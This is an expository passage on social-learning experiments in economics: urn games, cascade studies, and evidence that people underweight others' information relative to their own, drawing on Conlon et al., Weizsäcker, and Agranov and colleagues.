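In *Individual vs. Social Learning*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) found that participants' decisions became more accurate over time, but that seeing another person's choices did not make them more accurate. Participants received a series of private signals about an unknown state and repeatedly chose an action to match it. Some worked alone, some could see the past actions of a person working alone, and some were in pairs whose members saw each other's past actions.

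The median participant extracted about 20 percent of the information available in the other person's actions when only one of the two could see the other, and 1.6 percent when both could. The second case is harder because if Ann partly copies Bob, some of what Bob then sees in her choice is his own earlier choice. In a pair, Ann can only have copied Bob, whereas in a group of eight she could also have copied six others. Evdokimov and Garfagnini report that participants in these pairs treated their partner's actions as though they were unconnected to their own.

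Agranov and colleagues conclude from the contrast with their own results that group size matters. If so, it must matter mostly between two people and four, because their groups of four gained nearly as much as their groups of eight. This is plausible, since one partner adds little information. In the third round of the urn game with private balls, an error-free player is right 60 percent of the time on her own, 65 percent if she sees one partner's guess, 68 percent with three partners and 73 percent with seven. Participants and experimenters could easily miss a gain of five points. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so group size may not be the whole explanation.

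### Whether people use others too little

In the illustration above, players would have done better if they had given others' guesses more than twice as much weight as they did. In most other experiments, people also favour their own information, even when the other person provides raw evidence that needs no interpretation.

Conlon et al. asked 500 people in Chennai, India, to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. The number was equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16. In one round, each participant drew two sets of balls, of one, five or nine balls each. In another, a partner drew the second set, and the two could discuss what they had seen before guessing privately. The experimenters paid both partners equally for one randomly chosen guess, so neither had a reason to hide information.

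When participants drew the second set themselves, each additional ball in red's lead over white raised their guess by 0.52 balls on average. When a partner drew it, each raised the guess by 0.24 balls, 54 percent less. A partner's draws also improved the guesses less. An extra draw of one's own in the second set raised expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, compared with 0.57 rupees for an extra draw by the partner.

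Partners might simply have communicated badly, so Conlon et al. tried several ways of making sure that each person knew exactly what the other had drawn:

| How participants learned of the partner's draws | Response to them, compared with own draws |
|---|---|
| First experiment, Chennai, 500 people | |
| The experimenter told them | 86% weaker |
| The experimenter told them, then they talked to the partner | 46% weaker |
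| Second experiment, Chennai, 292 people | |
| The experimenter told them | 58% weaker |
| They sat beside the partner and watched the draws | 41% weaker |
| Third experiment, online, 4,489 people | |
| The screen showed the partner's totals | 17% weaker |
| The screen showed the partner's draws one by one | 19% weaker |
| The same, but they no longer clicked to make their own draws | 4% weaker, which could be chance |

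The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size varies a lot, and the second experiment ended early because of the pandemic, with 292 of a planned 800 participants. Distrust cannot explain the result for people who watched the balls come out of the urn. Higher stakes did not reduce the bias in the second and third experiments. In the online experiment, 77 percent of participants said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but in the version that showed the partner's totals, these people still responded 15 percent less to their partner's draws than to their own.

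The last row is the most relevant to the urn game. People seem to favour evidence they did something to obtain, even if they only clicked a button. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, the computer drew every ball without any action from the players, so they probably did not favour their own draws by much.

If players gave their own draws more weight than everyone else's, the others' guesses would become more useful. Suppose that red leads by 21 to 19 and that Ann drew one red and four green. If she counts everyone else's balls at half weight, she gets 11 red and 11.5 green, and guesses green. Bob, who drew four red and one green and weights the balls the same way, finds red clearly ahead. Because each player overweights different balls, their mistakes partly cancel.

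Conlon et al. studied other people's evidence, while a larger body of experiments concerns other people's choices. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined data from 13 cascade experiments, in which people with private signals guess in turn, as in Anderson and Holt's study. He used participants' actual behavior, not that of perfect reasoners, to work out how often following others was the right choice in each situation. When the better choice was to follow others against their own signal, participants got it wrong more often than not. On average, they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

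Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that Weizsäcker's method overstates the bias. It estimates the signals' accuracy from the data, although the experimenters had set that accuracy and told participants what it was. In a small sample, signals can by chance be right more or less often than their stated accuracy implies, so participants can appear to have missed opportunities they could not have known about. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood the game correctly but chose with some random error, Weizsäcker's method made them look biased towards their own signals.

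Using the announced accuracy and nearly the same data, they found a smaller bias in the same direction:

- Participants needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before they abandoned their own signal.
- They followed others in 60 percent of the cases where they should have, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92 percent of the time.
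- They earned 87 percent of what they could have in the first kind of case and 93 percent in the second, so the bias cost them little.

Reluctance on this scale would do almost no harm in the urn game with public signals, provided that players knew how reliable the others were. In the earlier example, a player finds red ahead while five of the others guess green and two guess red. The odds that she is wrong are about 7 to 1, so she would switch even if she insisted on odds of 2 to 1. Real players reacted more weakly than this to the others' guesses. With forty balls and red ahead by four, a player alongside others who each choose red 62 percent of the time would choose red about 75 percent of the time if she followed the majority. If she looked at only one of them, as in the model, she would choose red about 65 percent of the time.

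People may hesitate to follow others partly because they doubt how others reach their choices. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, put 18 people at a time into networks. Each person got one private signal that was right 70 percent of the time, then guessed repeatedly while seeing the guesses of the people they were connected to. In one network, a "gatekeeper" could see everyone's guesses. After the first round she knew far more than anyone else, so the others would have done best to copy her second guess, but many did not.

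Their caution had some basis, because gatekeepers whose own signal put them in the minority often followed it anyway. In a follow-up, the experimenters gave the gatekeeper no signal and told everyone so. This removed over 70 percent of the errors that gatekeepers in the minority had made, and the other players copied gatekeepers more. In the urn game with public signals, nobody has private evidence, so the only reasons to distrust the others' guesses are that they may have counted carelessly or copied each other.
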